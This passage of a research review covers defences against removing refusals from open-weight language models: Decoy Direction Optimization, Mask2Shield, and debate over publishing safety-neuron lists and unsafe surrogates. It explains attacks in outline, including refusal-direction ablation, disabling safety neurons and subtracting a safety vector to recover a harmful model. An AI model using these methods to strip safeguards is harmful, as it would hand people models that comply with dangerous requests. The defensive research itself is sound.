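A list of safety neurons seems more useful to an attacker than a general method, because it gives exact locations in one model. Such lists can be short. SafeTune found about 450 candidate neurons in the clinical assistant that Seth and colleagues repaired. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that disabled fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers and had an average success rate of 76.9% across more than 20 open-weight models.

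Yet that attack computed its own list from the model's activations, as anyone with the weights can. A published list saves an attacker some computing but reveals nothing they could not find themselves. It also describes only one version of one model, and further fine-tuning may make it out of date.

The unsafe surrogates behind RESTA and EnchTable are a clearer exception. Each is a finished harmful model that anyone with the file can use. Deleting the surrogate is not enough if the developer publishes the vector, because the vector is the difference between the aligned model and the surrogate. Anyone with the aligned model can subtract the vector from it to recover the surrogate.

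Making another unsafe copy of an old 7-billion-parameter model adds little risk, because thousands of unsafe copies are already online. The risk is much greater for a model whose weights are private, because a leak would release both the model and a version without refusals. Developers can avoid making an unsafe copy by calculating the vector from the ordinary base and chat versions, as Safe LoRA does, although the repair may then be less precise.

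The fine-tuned models that Seth and colleagues are releasing are a milder case. They refuse fewer harmful requests, but the largest has just 8 billion parameters and none was trained on intentionally harmful data. Seth and colleagues point out that lower refusal rates do not mean the models acquired new hazardous knowledge. Other researchers need such models to compare repairs fairly, and an attacker could make one with an ordinary set of coding examples.

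### What researchers publish and withhold

In SafeTune's ethics statement, Seth and colleagues admit the risk of misuse and set out the most detailed policy for limiting it. They release no harmful training data or prompts, publish refusal rates instead of the models' harmful responses, and release the weakened models in stages. Their licence lets anyone read the code and use it free of charge for research, education and audits, but forbids commercial use and any use that weakens the safety of deployed models. They deliberately chose a licence that does not qualify as open source so that they could restrict misuse.

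SafeTune's licence is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Weight arithmetic takes a few lines of code, the underlying methods are in published papers, and someone who plans to break the law will probably ignore licence terms. The licence may have more effect on legitimate users. A company that wants to repair a commercial medical assistant has to negotiate a separate licence, although the library is meant to help such developers. The restriction does give Lexsi Labs, which publishes SafeTune, legal grounds to act against a business that uses the code to remove refusals from models and openly sells them.

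Muhamed and colleagues built a stronger version of the existing attack to test their defence. They acknowledge that their analysis of why defences fail could help attackers, but judge that the benefit to defenders outweighs this risk, partly because the stronger attack is a natural extension of public methods. They release code for testing defences but no new models without refusals.

Other papers on repairs give misuse less attention. The impact statement for SafeReAct lists only benefits. The limitations section of the SPECTRA paper covers stronger attacks and untested side effects but does not mention that someone could reverse the method.

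*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, lists malicious exploitation among the field's risks, along with false confidence from incomplete explanations. The survey comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers, so its contributors evidently think open publication is worthwhile for much of this work.

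The evidence on added risk supports treating methods and finished products differently. Withholding a description of ROSI would deprive defenders of a repair, while attackers would still have the method it came from. Withholding an unsafe surrogate hinders other researchers less, since they can usually test a repair without it.

Some proposals focus instead on how models are released, run and hosted. Hadley's article in *CTC Sentinel* suggests that developers test how well a model resists the removal of refusals before they release its weights, and proposes obligations for inference providers, the companies that run models for others. Muhamed and colleagues note that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, already assigns some monitoring to platforms that host models. Such measures would affect people who download or rent a modified model, but not someone who modifies one at home.

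### How Decoy Direction Optimization misleads an attacker

Attackers usually estimate the refusal direction as defenders do, by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) makes this comparison misleading by adding a stronger false signal to the model before release, while leaving the real refusal mechanism in place.

Muhamed and colleagues first estimate the true direction r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then take over a few feed-forward neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each of these neurons measures a, the extent to which its input points along r, and adds this vector to the residual stream:

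s · βa² · σ(βa) · u.

Here u is a decoy direction at right angles to r, s sets the size of the decoy signal, β sets how sharply it responds, and σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. With s and β both equal to 1, the decoy signal has size 8.6 when a = 3, 0.7 when a = 1, and 0.4 when a = −3. It is therefore large mainly when the model already detects a strong reason to refuse.

Suppose, for example, that activations consist of two numbers, that the true difference between average activations is (2, 0), and that the decoy adds 10 to the second number on harmful requests. The attacker then measures a difference of (2, 10), which points almost entirely along the decoy. Removing that direction leaves about 96% of the refusal signal.

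A theorem in the paper limits how much of the real mechanism the attacker can hit:

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ₁ − ρ).

An overlap of 0 means that the attacker's direction misses refusal completely, and 1 means that it lies within the refusal mechanism. In the attacker's measurements, σ₁ is the strength of the decoy, ρ is the strength of everything else, and ρ_R is the part of ρ that comes from refusal. If σ₁ = 12, ρ = 2 and ρ_R = 1, the overlap is at most 0.1. The theorem assumes that the decoy is exactly at right angles to the refusal mechanism and stronger than everything else combined. It also covers only a single estimate, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who measures the model again after each attempt.

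Random decoys gave little protection (attacks still succeeded 72.3% of the time), so DDO trains the decoy directions while keeping the model's other weights fixed. The training rewards refusals of harmful requests, unchanged answers to harmless ones, and errors by a simulated attacker. Another term rewards answers that open with a refusal, because otherwise the model could start to comply and then refuse mid-sentence. Without that term, attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. One training run takes about two minutes on a single A100.

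### How well the decoys hold up

The table compares DDO with three defences that train the whole model, all on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal features are under attack, and RepBend reshapes its internal representations. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates.

| Defence | Standard attack | Automated weight editing | Repeated attack, worst case | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
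|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breaker | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

DDO kept the standard attack's success rate below 10% in all six model families in the main tests. It was less effective against automated weight editing, where RepBend did much better. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that full training spreads refusal over many weights, while a few edited neurons are easier to isolate.

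No defence in the table reliably stopped an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction. The 65% for DDO comes from a version with eight groups of decoys, so a developer cannot count on getting both that figure and the 1.8% in the same model. With a fixed total strength, spreading the signal evenly over four decoys makes each half as strong. In one test, increasing the number of groups from one to four raised the success rate of an attack on a single direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered that of a broader attack from 5% to 2%.

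DDO also makes the model somewhat worse for ordinary users. The Llama model's score on MT-Bench fell from 7.89 to 7.38, and it refused slightly more harmless prompts. A further edit that removed a direction for mistaken refusals raised the share of harmless prompts the model answered to 99.2%.

A more serious limitation is that the study assumes attackers do not fine-tune the model and have never had the unprotected version. Its results provide no evidence that decoys would prevent fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples. DDO also cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public, because an attacker can use those instead. It makes most sense for a new model whose developer applies it before the first release.

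The protection also depends on attackers not knowing which neurons were edited. Attackers who searched for these neurons only partly recovered harmful answers, because the decoys also misled the search. A list of the edited neurons would let them skip the search, so developers can describe DDO openly but should keep each protected model's list private.

### Mask2Shield and attacks on neurons

Mask2Shield counters a different attack, in which someone disables the neurons that a model relies on most to refuse requests. It trains the model to refuse without those neurons.

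Ying and colleagues first use probes to find the neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. They then train on 600 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. For the harmful prompt, they switch off the selected neurons during the first 50 tokens of the response, so the model has to learn to produce a refusal with the rest of its network. For the harmless prompt, all neurons stay on, and the model learns to match the answers of a frozen copy of the original. The combined loss is

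L = 5 · L_refuse + 0.5 · L_match,

where L_refuse is the prediction error on the refusal and L_match is the KL divergence from the original model's answers. After training, all the neurons are available again.

To test the method fairly, the researchers reran the attack's search for safety neurons in each protected model. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests succeeded after the attack and each model's maths accuracy without an attack.

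| Model | Successes, original | Successes, protected | Maths, original | Maths, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 1 | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 1 | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 30 | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 35 | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 44 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The number of successes fell in all ten models, from 80–279 per model to 1–44. Gemma had the worst side effect, losing about a fifth of its maths accuracy. Most training runs took less than an hour on one GPU, but the method updates every weight and needs a second copy of the model in memory, so very large models would require a lot of computing resources.

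Both parts of the loss were necessary. In three models trained on the same data without switching neurons off, 120 to 225 attacks still succeeded, and switching off random neurons was hardly better. Training without the second term stopped nearly all attacks, but 27 to 73 of 100 answers to maths problems contained refusal phrases.

Protected models also resisted a second attack, which uses a different rule to choose which neurons to disable. Its developers had reported an average success rate of about 96% against unprotected models on HarmBench. The attack succeeded 1% of the time on a protected Gemma model and 12% on a protected Llama-2 model. Disabling more neurons in a protected 1-billion-parameter Llama model never allowed more than 18 of 313 requests to succeed, and the model stopped producing valid text before it became compliant.

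These results concern only attacks that disable a small share of neurons. Ying and colleagues do not claim that Mask2Shield resists retraining, unrestricted weight editing or the removal of a refusal direction. DDO's main tests do not include this kind of neuron attack. Using only one of the two defences would leave a model open to the attacks the other addresses, and using both would still leave it open to fine-tuning.

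### Whether hiding the direction would hinder later repairs

DDO interferes with a measurement that defenders also use. Suppose a hospital downloads a protected model, fine-tunes it on medical records and finds that it refuses less often. If the decoys survive the fine-tuning, ROSI would mostly measure the decoy direction. In the earlier example with two numbers, only about a fifth of each push would go towards refusal. The hospital could make the edit five times stronger, but that would also make the decoy part five times larger, which might damage the model's other abilities.

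The hospital would probably notice if the repair failed, because ROSI tests how each candidate direction affects refusals before using it, and a decoy should do badly in that test. The hospital would then know that it had no usable direction, but it still could not repair the model this way.

SPECTRA takes its direction from the model as it was before fine-tuning, which helps only if that version has no decoys. The model's developer can keep an unprotected copy, or just the clean direction, for its own repairs. Sharing either with customers would help them repair their models, but a leak would give attackers what DDO is supposed to hide.

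Repairs that do not depend on a measured direction should be less affected, such as training on a single refusal, which works through examples, and SafeMERGE, which compares weights. Weight arithmetic needs matching reference models, because subtracting an unprotected base model from a protected chat model would put the decoys into the safety vector. HyperSafe reads activations, so its developers might have to retrain it for protected models. Auditors who check a model's refusal direction for safety drift could also draw the wrong conclusion unless they know about the decoys.

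Mask2Shield could affect repairs that edit individual neurons, such as MSCP and NLSR. These repairs may be less effective if refusal no longer depends on a small set of neurons. But refusals that depend on more neurons might survive ordinary fine-tuning better and need less repair. Ying and colleagues test deletion of neurons, not further training, so their results do not show whether either effect occurs.

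It makes sense for a developer who publishes a fine-tuned model to repair it first and add the protection last. DDO is fast enough for this, and it may also help with the repair. With DDO, Mistral-7B answered 5.7% of plain harmful requests, down from 40.6%, and GLM-4-9B answered 0.3%, down from 26.1%. However, these models had weak refusals to begin with and had not lost them through specialised training, so DDO still needs to be tested as a repair for models with safety drift.
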